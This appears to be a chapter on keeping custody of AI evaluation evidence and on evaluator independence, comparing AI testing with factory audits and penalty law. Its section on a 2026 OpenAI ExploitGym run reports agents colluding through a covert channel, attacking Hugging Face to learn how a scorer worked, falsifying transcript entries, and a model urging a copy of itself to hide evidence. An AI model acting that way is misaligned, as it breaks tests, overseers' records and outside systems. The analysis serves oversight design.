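Custody of the test questions is as important as custody of the model's answers. A developer that has the questions in advance can distort the results even if the transcripts are authentic. It can train its model on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and the score will then overstate what the model can do on new problems. In a test of dangerous abilities, the developer has the opposite incentive and could train the model to fail those particular questions.

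FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, became the subject of a dispute over an AI developer's access to the test used to measure its model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, created it with mathematicians from many universities. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this.

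Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and that a separate holdout set would allow independent checks. It also admitted that it should have been more open with the contributors. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders couldn't confirm that it had kept it. A developer can also benefit from seeing questions without training on them, for example by adjusting its tools to suit them. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The gap between that result and the score OpenAI announced is weak evidence of misuse, because the released model, the computing power and the set of problems all differed from those in the announcement.

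A holdout set helps only if it is large enough. If a model solves 30% of 250 questions that the developer has seen and 20% of 50 that it hasn't, the 10-point gap looks suspicious. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 250 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 50) = 6.4 percentage points

so the 95% margin is about 12.5 points, and chance could explain the whole difference. With 250 questions in each set, the margin falls to 7.5 points and the same gap would be significant. The questions also have to be equally difficult in both sets, which is easiest to arrange by dividing them at random before the developer sees any.

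A private test question becomes less private the first time an evaluator uses it, because outside evaluators normally reach a model through the developer's own servers, which receive every question in full. ARC Prize describes the set it uses to test commercial models as "semi-private" for this reason. Evaluators can ask the developer not to keep the questions, but they can't inspect its servers to check. They can replace used questions with new ones, which is expensive, or run the test in an enclave, which is slow.

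The evaluator's custody needs checking too. An evaluator who dislikes a result could quietly drop some questions or change the scoring. Depositing a hash of the questions and scoring rules before the test would let the developer prove later that someone had changed them.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In OpenAI's tests in July 2026, the models being tested were another party with an interest in the records, because they tried to find out how the test worked and to change the evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

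On 8 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit weaknesses in software. Some agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and others used an internal model. Each was supposed to work in isolation. But mistakes in the benchmark made some tasks impossible, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found a way to communicate through a system that OpenAI's agents used to install software. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

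The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret codes that served as proof of success. They didn't use them because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI hadn't implemented that check. Many of the agents looked for a way around the check they believed existed, and on 11 July about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have cared more about learning how the scorer worked than about stealing answers.

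Some agents also falsified records of their own actions. The investigators found false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. These entries showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the falsification they saw was small in scale. Wijk and colleagues report that at least 20% of the agents in their data expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

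In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not people. That is less sinister than trying to deceive OpenAI's staff, but it doesn't make the records more reliable. A regulator who relied on one of those transcripts would have read the same false entry as the scorer.

By 13 July, the agents had found a way to falsify new transcript entries as the system recorded them, but not to change existing ones. A hash chain would therefore have made little difference, because it protects entries only after they are recorded and would have preserved the false ones. The test-ban designers' rule about signing close to the sensor is more relevant. The record of a command needs to come from a system that the agent can't reach, just as a seismometer's signing unit has to be out of the host's reach.

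It also helped that the transcripts included the agents' private reasoning, which investigators could compare with the recorded actions and the messages on the board. The agents often discussed their plans openly in this reasoning and showed no sign of trying to alter it. This may not work with later models, because an agent that expected investigators to read its reasoning would have a motive to disguise it too.

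Nothing in the investigation suggests that OpenAI altered the transcripts. But if it had passed them to a regulator without checking them, it would have submitted false records in good faith, as Chevron says it did in Colorado.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators depended on OpenAI for nearly all their evidence. They worked at its offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI had planned only the first, from 29 to 31 July. After they raised questions about how the company had put together its datasets, OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August. They noted in their second private report that the data was incomplete, and the company supplied a fuller set for a third visit on 15 and 16 August.

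By the end, the investigators had the messages from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. A small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing, and some times in their charts were reconstructed. OpenAI deserves credit for providing more data each time they asked. Custody still mattered, because the investigators had no independent list of what OpenAI held and discovered the gaps by working with the data. If the company had deposited a hash and a serial number for every transcript as the run ended, the investigators could have checked on the first day whether any were missing or altered.

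OpenAI also set the investigation's scope, which covered 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July onwards. The investigation left out earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repetition. OpenAI published its own report, but the investigators didn't see it in advance or try to confirm its claims.

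OpenAI could remove any information from the public report that wasn't already public, except the general scope and terms of the investigators' work. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text didn't mention, and they said that it hadn't. Their private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some others.

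This statement gives readers a reason to trust the redacted report, but they have to take the investigators' word for it. Arms-control engineers have worked on a technical alternative. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes a device called the Red Box, which signs monitoring data before the host country reviews it. The host can then redact sensitive parts without making the other side doubt that what it receives is authentic. A developer could do something similar by depositing a separate hash for each entry in a transcript. If it later removed entry 212, the hash would remain as evidence that the entry had existed, and anyone could check that the other entries were unchanged.

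Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, too many for three people to read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it spent roughly $400,000 in free credits from the company on the investigation, using OpenAI's models to help analyse evidence of misconduct by OpenAI's models.

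There is no sign that these models concealed anything, but concealment is plausible because GPT-5.6 Sol had previously tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. Ordinary mistakes are a more likely problem. If the analysis caught only half of the falsified transcripts, the true share would be about 14%, not 7%. Investigators could estimate the detection rate by planting falsified transcripts and counting how many the analysis catches. They could also read a random sample in full and have another company's model repeat part of the work.

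The investigators also knew that a damaging report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. An embedded evaluator with a standing right of access would have less reason to worry about future invitations, and could have started collecting records while the agents were still running.

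## Independence of the people who check

The investigators who spent six days at OpenAI knew that outsiders might not be invited again if the report was harsh. Factory auditors have a similar worry, and the best experiment on removing it took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how auditors got work and were paid, then measured whether they reported more honestly.

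### How plants in Gujarat hired their own auditors

Gujarat's High Court introduced environmental audits in 1996 because inspections seemed to be failing. Plants that could pollute heavily had to submit an audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent their report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

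The court tried to limit the conflict of interest. Each audit team needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and a plant that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity.

These safeguards failed. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, but properly auditing a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and making up the readings. An auditor who took every sample had to charge more than one who took none, and a plant that disliked an honest report could hire someone else the next year.

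Everyone involved knew that the data was unreliable. The regulator thought the audits were useless for enforcement and gave most of them only a formal review. Industry went to court, unsuccessfully, to have the audit requirement abolished, complaining that the regulator never followed up on the reports.

### Four changes tested together

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

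Plants in the new system couldn't choose their auditor, because the researchers assigned one by lottery. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, which covered the cost of the work and left a small profit. Engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually about ten days later. The auditors knew the odds of a back-check, but the visits were unannounced. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

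A 20% sample deters repeated fabrication more strongly than its size suggests. An auditor who invents the readings from one visit has an 80% chance of escaping a back-check. Over ten such visits, the chance of escaping every time falls to 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, if the colleges choose each visit independently. The colleges also had no commercial reason to protect or discredit the auditors, because the colleges' own certificates covered a different class of plant.

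To calculate the accuracy bonus, the researchers first compared the two readings for each pollutant:

difference = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

Each auditor's overall figure was the mean of two averages, one of the differences for six water pollutants and one of the differences for three air pollutants. If an auditor's water readings were 0.4 standard deviations too low on average and the air readings 0.2 too low, the overall figure would be −0.3. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees, so the bonus cost the fund nothing extra.

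Pollution can change a lot in ten days, so a single mismatch would have been weak evidence against an auditor. Averaging over many readings made the comparison fairer.

### Effects on the reports and on pollution

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. The auditors' readings were 0.3 standard deviations too low on average, and 29% of the readings falsely showed the plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, perhaps because a very clean result would have looked suspicious.

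Under the new system, the share of false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of them in the second year), and they reported more truthfully at the plants that hadn't hired them than at the plants that had. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Accurate reports exposed them to the harshest penalties, which the regulator kept for plants far above the limit.

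The new system still had gaps. Plants knew the date of an audit in advance and could run their pollution controls harder that day. About 30% of the plants submitted no audit, and the rate was similar under both systems. The experiment also lasted only two years, so plants and auditors had little time to find ways around the new system.

Every plant in the new system got all four changes, so the results can't show which mattered most. Testing every combination would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, probably too few plants per group for a clear answer. There is some evidence, though not from a randomized comparison, that the bonus improved accuracy in the second year.

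Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency, despite the back-checks. If the researchers had raised the fee without back-checks, auditors could have kept the extra money and still taken side payments from the plants. A lottery at the old fees would have given auditors jobs they couldn't afford to do properly. This reasoning is plausible, and if it's right, a government that copies only the cheapest part of the package can't count on the same results.

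### Different results in China

China's central government took control of air-quality readings from city officials and later had private companies run monitoring stations. Officials who can no longer edit the readings may still be able to influence the company that maintains the instruments, since its technicians work in their city. An outside operator is independent only if the people whose performance it measures can't reward or punish it.

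Evidence from China's pilot carbon markets is more encouraging. *Integrity of firms' emissions reporting in China's early carbon markets* (Zhang et al., 2019) compared the emissions that companies reported with the figures that outside verifiers approved, and found errors but no evidence of deliberate misreporting. The comparison would miss any false figure that the verifiers accepted. Carbon prices in the pilots were also low, so companies had little to gain from cheating. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that self-reported data is corrupt wherever a company has some interest in the result.

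### The parts of independence

An auditor can be independent in some respects and dependent in others. The table shows how the two systems in Gujarat dealt with each.

| Question | Old system | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the checker? | The plant | A lottery |
| Who pays? | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a fixed fee |
| Who sets the scope? | The court, in a standard format | The same |
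| Who controls access? | The plant knows the date in advance | The same, plus unannounced back-checks |
| Who receives the report? | The plant and the regulator | The same |
| Who decides on future work? | The plant, for up to three years running | A new lottery each year |

Duflo and colleagues didn't need to change the audits' scope or the auditors' right to report, because the court had settled both for every plant. AI evaluation has no standard format, so each developer negotiates these terms with each evaluator.

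Letting a firm choose its own checker can bias the results even if every candidate is honest. Suppose five evaluators would test the same model for dangerous skills, and their methods give scores with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A developer that knows their methods and hires the one likely to give the lowest score will get a result about 3.5 points below the average of the five. The effect is the same as running one test five times and reporting the lowest score. Choosing the evaluator by lottery would remove this bias, though the score would still depend on which evaluator was drawn.

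The prospect of a future job can also influence a checker. American law bars an accounting firm from auditing a company for a year if someone who worked on the audit becomes the company's chief executive or finance chief. A similar waiting period would be harder to enforce in AI, where developers and evaluators recruit from the same small group of specialists, and evaluators would lose some good staff. But without one, assessors who hope to work for a developer have a reason to be lenient with it.

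### Negotiating the right to publish

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed a few days later. Two people told Reuters anonymously that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). By 8 October, Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators.

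Anthropic told Reuters that this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators until they had learned how its models work. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether the redactions were major.

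The companies are legitimately concerned that an evaluator who works at one developer and then another could carry trade secrets between them. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Either measure would protect secrets but somewhat reduce independence. Employees may speak less freely with a colleague in the room, and an evaluator with only one client has more to lose from a dispute.

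Information about how a company trains its models can be both a trade secret and important evidence about their safety. A contract that Reuters saw let the developer keep confidential information out of the evaluator's published report. METR disclosed, as a caveat to readers, that OpenAI also had approval rights over its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic described the terms it had reached with METR on 15 October. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company made the arrangement because it can't publish all the evidence about its models' safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can instead examine the evidence in private and publish their reasoning and conclusions.

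Reuters reported that six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its own practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

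Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve the report |
| Second | More internal information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

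METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after the review. Starting a new evaluator with a small job is reasonable, but the evaluator then has to earn the right to publish freely from the company it is judging.

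Boero (2026) wrote in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic would be unable to silence METR. This is true of METR's conclusions, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, showed that Anthropic could still withhold much of the evidence.

The assessment examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR used its right to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

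These redactions matter more than they would for a simple measurement. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Another expert might have interpreted the evidence differently, but the redactions prevent outside experts from seeing it.

METR had fewer such difficulties earlier in the year, when it assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The companies decided what non-public information METR could disclose, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that they redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The two assessments covered different questions, so they aren't directly comparable. But evaluators who get closer to a developer's research will probably see more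 evidence that they can't publish.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November and has given each a different job. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what they may see, including saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
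|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether the safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can interview |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test its monitoring | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
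| Goodfire | Study the inside of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics soon pointed out that this fell short of the pledge Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of an assessment team and the employees they speak to. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.) In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the arrangement is less than Altman pledged, but thinks that OpenAI picked credible assessors and deserves credit for acting voluntarily. OpenAI presents the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, which doesn't specify how much access an evaluator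 should have.

An investigation with a narrow scope can still be serious. METR can set its own priorities and run its own experiments within the training run that OpenAI selected. That run is OpenAI's largest, so OpenAI is very unlikely to have selected it for being unimportant. But METR won't learn from this assessment what happened in the other runs.

Apollo's agreement has the most detailed rules on publication. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, even when that information supports a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

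Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. (The agreement calls this confirmation an "attestation", but here it comes from the company, not a chip.) Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs or if OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI declined and there was no other evidence, Apollo could say only that the company had refused to give a confirmation, and explain how this limited its conclusions.

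The rule protects OpenAI from mistakes and office rumours. It also gives OpenAI the most control over facts that only its employees know, such as why a manager ignored a warning. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview, so it influences this evidence even before the interviews begin. An assessor who wanted to reduce that influence could ask to pick interviewees at random from a staff list, much as the Gujarat researchers picked readings to back-check.

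Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than auditing because its main purpose is to help OpenAI improve its models. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is a good sign about the firm's motives, but the episode also shows that an assessor's most valuable future customer may be the company it is assessing.

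### Employees who talk to evaluators

Evaluators also depend on employees who will tell them where to look. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees. A spokesperson said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

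Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed the two researchers' account. It said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was completing the contracts. It announced the contracts about a month later.

The public evidence doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed Balesni and Korbak. A company can have reason to discipline staff who pass confidential material outside approved channels, even to an evaluator. But employees who believe their account will be more careful about what they tell Apollo or METR, whatever the real reason was. With written rules on which conversations with evaluators are allowed, employees would know what they could safely say, and the company could act against real leaks without seeming to punish candour.

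METR proposed on 14 October that developers let evaluators interview staff in private. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have asked in an open letter for broad access, independent control of findings, and protection from retaliation.

### Who pays, and what else they buy

*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. It does accept free access to models and free use of them, which would be expensive to buy. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still can't assess an unreleased model unless the developer lets it in. METR's list of assessments shows that it examined most American models in partnership with the companies. It could evaluate Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement because their developers had published the models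 for anyone to run.

Anthropic's agreement with Accenture, a consulting company, is more conventional. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. Anthropic will fund the evaluations directly (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026), although it says that pooled or government funding would be better and argues that neither exists yet.

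Stanciuc also points out that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. By Anthropic's own standard, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could afford to lose the fee. Even all of Anthropic's $1 billion would come to $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. A small nonprofit that relied on the same money might not survive a dispute. The operational tie is harder to dismiss, because if Accenture reported serious faults in Claude, it would be criticising a tool that its own staff use and that it helps other businesses adopt.

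### Proposed standards for evaluators

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they justify. At Level 1, auditors examine the company for a limited time and rely heavily on information it provides. At each higher level, they get more evidence and have to take less on trust. Level 4 is continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers generally, and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

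The levels would help readers interpret phrases like "independently assessed", which could describe either a week of reading company documents or a year inside the company. Level 4 is based on roughly the same assumption about the operator that the IAEA makes when it approves equipment for nuclear inspections. None of the 2026 agreements is close to Level 4, because the developer can still withhold evidence from the public and decide what the evaluator can see.

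Other proposals classify evaluators by how much access they have to the model. With "black-box" access, evaluators can only give the model tasks and read its answers. "Grey-box" access adds some inside information, such as the model's private reasoning or a version without safeguards. "White-box" access lets them study the model's parameters and internal calculations. More access gives evaluators more ways to detect a model that recognises tests, but it doesn't make them more independent. METR has employee-like access at Anthropic and had to leave out most of its best evidence, while anyone who tests a public model through its ordinary service can publish everything.

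The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has published a standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. A shared minimum strengthens evaluators' position in negotiations, because a developer can't as easily replace an evaluator that insists on these conditions with one that doesn't. But evaluators wrote the standard and can apply it only to themselves. A developer can still hire a firm outside the association, and evaluators that turn down poor terms may lose the access they need.

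AEF-1 and the other proposals don't specify who selects the evaluator. Gujarat's old system had qualified auditors, a standard format and limits on how long an auditor could serve a plant, but much of its data was still false.

### Developer funding or a public body

The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that a public body should assign and pay the people who check AI developers. Under the Illinois law, each developer will instead hire its own auditor. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside. Even an honest evaluator who wants to return next year may choose a milder word when the evidence is ambiguous, as much of the evidence about AI is.

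There are also good arguments for accepting developer-funded access now. No public body has a comparable team ready, and the European Commission's unit for general-purpose models had only 36 staff when enforcement began. A law can take years to pass and implement, while METR's staff are already working inside Anthropic. They are learning which records matter and where the company's own tests are weak, which a future regulator would need to know.

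A lottery would also be harder to run for AI than in Gujarat, where 34 audit firms took part in the second year and could all do similar work. The few dozen AI evaluation organisations have different specialities, so SecureBio, for example, would be a poor choice to inspect a training run. A public body could hold a separate lottery for each speciality, but some might have only two or three entrants, some of which might already work for the developer.

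Public control doesn't guarantee honest data either. Chinese city officials under-reported their cities' pollution, and some American air monitors run by state and local governments stopped recording around pollution alerts. A government that wants its national AI companies to succeed could appoint lenient evaluators or cut the budget for evaluations.

American banks pay for their examiners but can't choose them. One regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, charges banks fees and uses the money to employ examiners, some of whom work full time inside the largest banks. The examiners can read confidential records without publishing them. But banks could still switch regulators by changing their legal form. The mortgage lender Countrywide did this in 2007 and moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that office after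 the financial crisis.

AI developers could adopt part of this model before any law requires it. Several could pay into a common fund, with fixed fees and a trustee who assigns evaluators from an agreed list. The money is already available, since Anthropic alone expects to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on evaluation capacity. Developers could also let a second evaluator read the unredacted evidence behind a report and state whether it reached the same conclusion. This would back-check the first evaluator's judgement without revealing trade secrets to the public. It would work best if the trustee picked both the report and the second evaluator at random.

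Until then, regulators should give more weight to a bad report from an evaluator the developer chose than to a good one. In the earlier example, a clean report from evaluators who detect 90% of backdoors reduced a 20% chance of one to 2.4%. If redactions and cautious wording keep a third of their discoveries from the regulator, the reporting rate falls to 60%, and a clean report reduces the chance only to

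0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) = 9.1%

A report that does describe a fault is equally convincing in both cases, because the evaluator had every reason to leave it out.

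## Outside evidence and penalties for false reports

An AI developer can limit what its evaluators publish, but it can't control everyone who might expose a false report. A company that its models have hacked has logs of its own, and an employee can go to the state. Exposure is a stronger deterrent if it also costs the developer money. For a firm that thinks only about money, a false report pays when

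g > p × F

where g is what the firm gains from the report, p is the chance that the regulator can prove it false, and F is the penalty. With a 10% chance of proof and a $1 million penalty, the firm expects to lose $100,000, so the threat deters only false reports that would gain it less than that.

Suppose a false evaluation result lets a developer release a model a month early and earn an extra $50 million. A $1 million penalty wouldn't deter the developer even if proof were certain. With a 10% chance of proof, the penalty would have to be at least $500 million. Raising the chance to 50% would cut that to $100 million.

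A 10% chance of proof may be optimistic, because proof depends on several steps. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone outside the firm has relevant evidence, a 40% chance that this evidence is clear enough to rule out ordinary measurement error, and a 50% chance that the regulator can then show that the firm didn't make an honest mistake. The chance of proof is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. The last step matters in California because the state's ban on false statements exempts reasonable ones made in good faith.

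Regulators also have to avoid punishing honest firms. If an honest report has a chance q of leading to a penalty, lying pays when

g > (p − q) × F

If p is 10% and q is 2%, the $1 million penalty deters only false reports that would gain the firm less than $80,000. A regulator who accuses firms on weak evidence therefore reduces the advantage of being honest.

The inequality leaves out reputation, criminal liability and the consciences of the people who write the reports, so it overstates how many firms will cheat. It shows whether a penalty would stop a firm that cared about none of these.

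### Maximum penalties in AI law

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model for, among other things, giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a request. The fine can be up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The American penalties are capped at fixed sums. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets California's maximum at $1 million per violation. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* sets the same limits as New York. All three penalties apply to false statements, missing documents, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own safety framework. Only the state's attorney general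 can sue for them.

The last column of the table applies the inequality to a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover and a 10% chance of proof.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Penalties apply from | Gains deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million | August 2026 | Below $60 million |
| California | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | Below $100,000 |
| New York | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 | Below $100,000, then $300,000 |
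| Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later | Below $100,000, then $300,000 |

The American maximum penalties were once higher. New York cut its limits from $10 million and $30 million to bring them closer to California's (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). California's own bill started with a maximum of $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. If a false report had a 10% chance of being proved, even a $10 million penalty would have deterred only firms that stood to gain less than $1 million from it. When the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the state's attorney general, Kwame Raoul, said that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" but called it a beginning (Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*).

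These limits may understate what a developer could lose. One false report might count as several violations, and the Illinois law preserves remedies under other laws, such as those against fraud. A large developer might also fear the publicity more than the fine. Still, a fixed limit deters a company less as it grows. One million dollars is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large developer" category and 0.005% for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The EU's percentage-based limit grows with the company.

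### Lower penalties for firms that report themselves

A regulator can also learn of more violations, without raising the chance of proof, by reducing the penalty for firms that confess. Kaplow and Shavell made this argument in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). With a 10% chance of proof and a $1 million penalty, a firm that breaks the law and doesn't confess expects to lose $100,000. If the regulator charges $99,000 to firms that confess, confessing is slightly cheaper. Breaking the law costs almost the same as before, so deterrence hardly changes. But the regulator learns of violations it would have missed and no longer has to spend money investigating the firms that confessed. Firms that dislike risk also gain, because they exchange a small chance of a large loss for a certain, smaller one.

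The right discount for self-reporting depends on the chance that the violation will be proved. A firm that puts this chance at 1% expects to lose only $10,000 by keeping quiet, so it won't confess if the fine for confessing is $99,000. A fine of $9,000 would bring the firm forward, but it would also make breaking the law very cheap. Self-reporting therefore still depends on outside evidence.

The EPA has used a version of this idea since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, the agency reduces or waives penalties for a facility that promptly discloses a violation, corrects it and takes steps to prevent another. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm, so a firm can't break the same rule every year and avoid penalties by disclosing it. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003.

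Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, compared later compliance at 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with compliance at about 19,300 that hadn't. They matched the two groups by industry and by their inspections, violations and enforcement actions over the previous two years. In the five years after disclosure, inspections of the disclosing facilities were more than twice as likely to find no violation, relative to the trend in the other group. This figure must refer to odds, because about 85% of inspections were already clean. Doubling the odds would raise that share to about 92% and cut the share of inspections that found a violation by nearly half, from 15% to about 8%.

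Inspectors also visited the disclosing facilities 21% less often, and 27% less often if the facility had a clean recent record. There was no clear reduction in visits to facilities with recent violations.

Toffel and Short acknowledge that inspectors may have been more lenient with firms that had disclosed violations, which would improve those firms' inspection records without reducing air pollution. Firms may also have disclosed violations because new managers had already decided to improve compliance. The version of the study published in 2011 also found better environmental performance, which leniency is less likely to explain. On balance, the evidence favours some real improvement, though firms were not randomly assigned to disclose.

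Toffel and Short cite earlier research that found firms were more likely to disclose violations after a recent inspection or prosecution. They also cite a study suggesting that firms did not disclose significant violations because doing so under the policy was not in their interest. A regulator who receives many reports of minor violations can't assume that there are no significant ones.

The penalty sections in California, New York and Illinois require courts to consider how severe a violation is, but they don't offer lower penalties to developers that report themselves. Such a discount would be easy to add, but to preserve deterrence, it should apply only to complete reports that arrive before the regulator starts asking questions.

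### Comparing power plants' readings with satellite data

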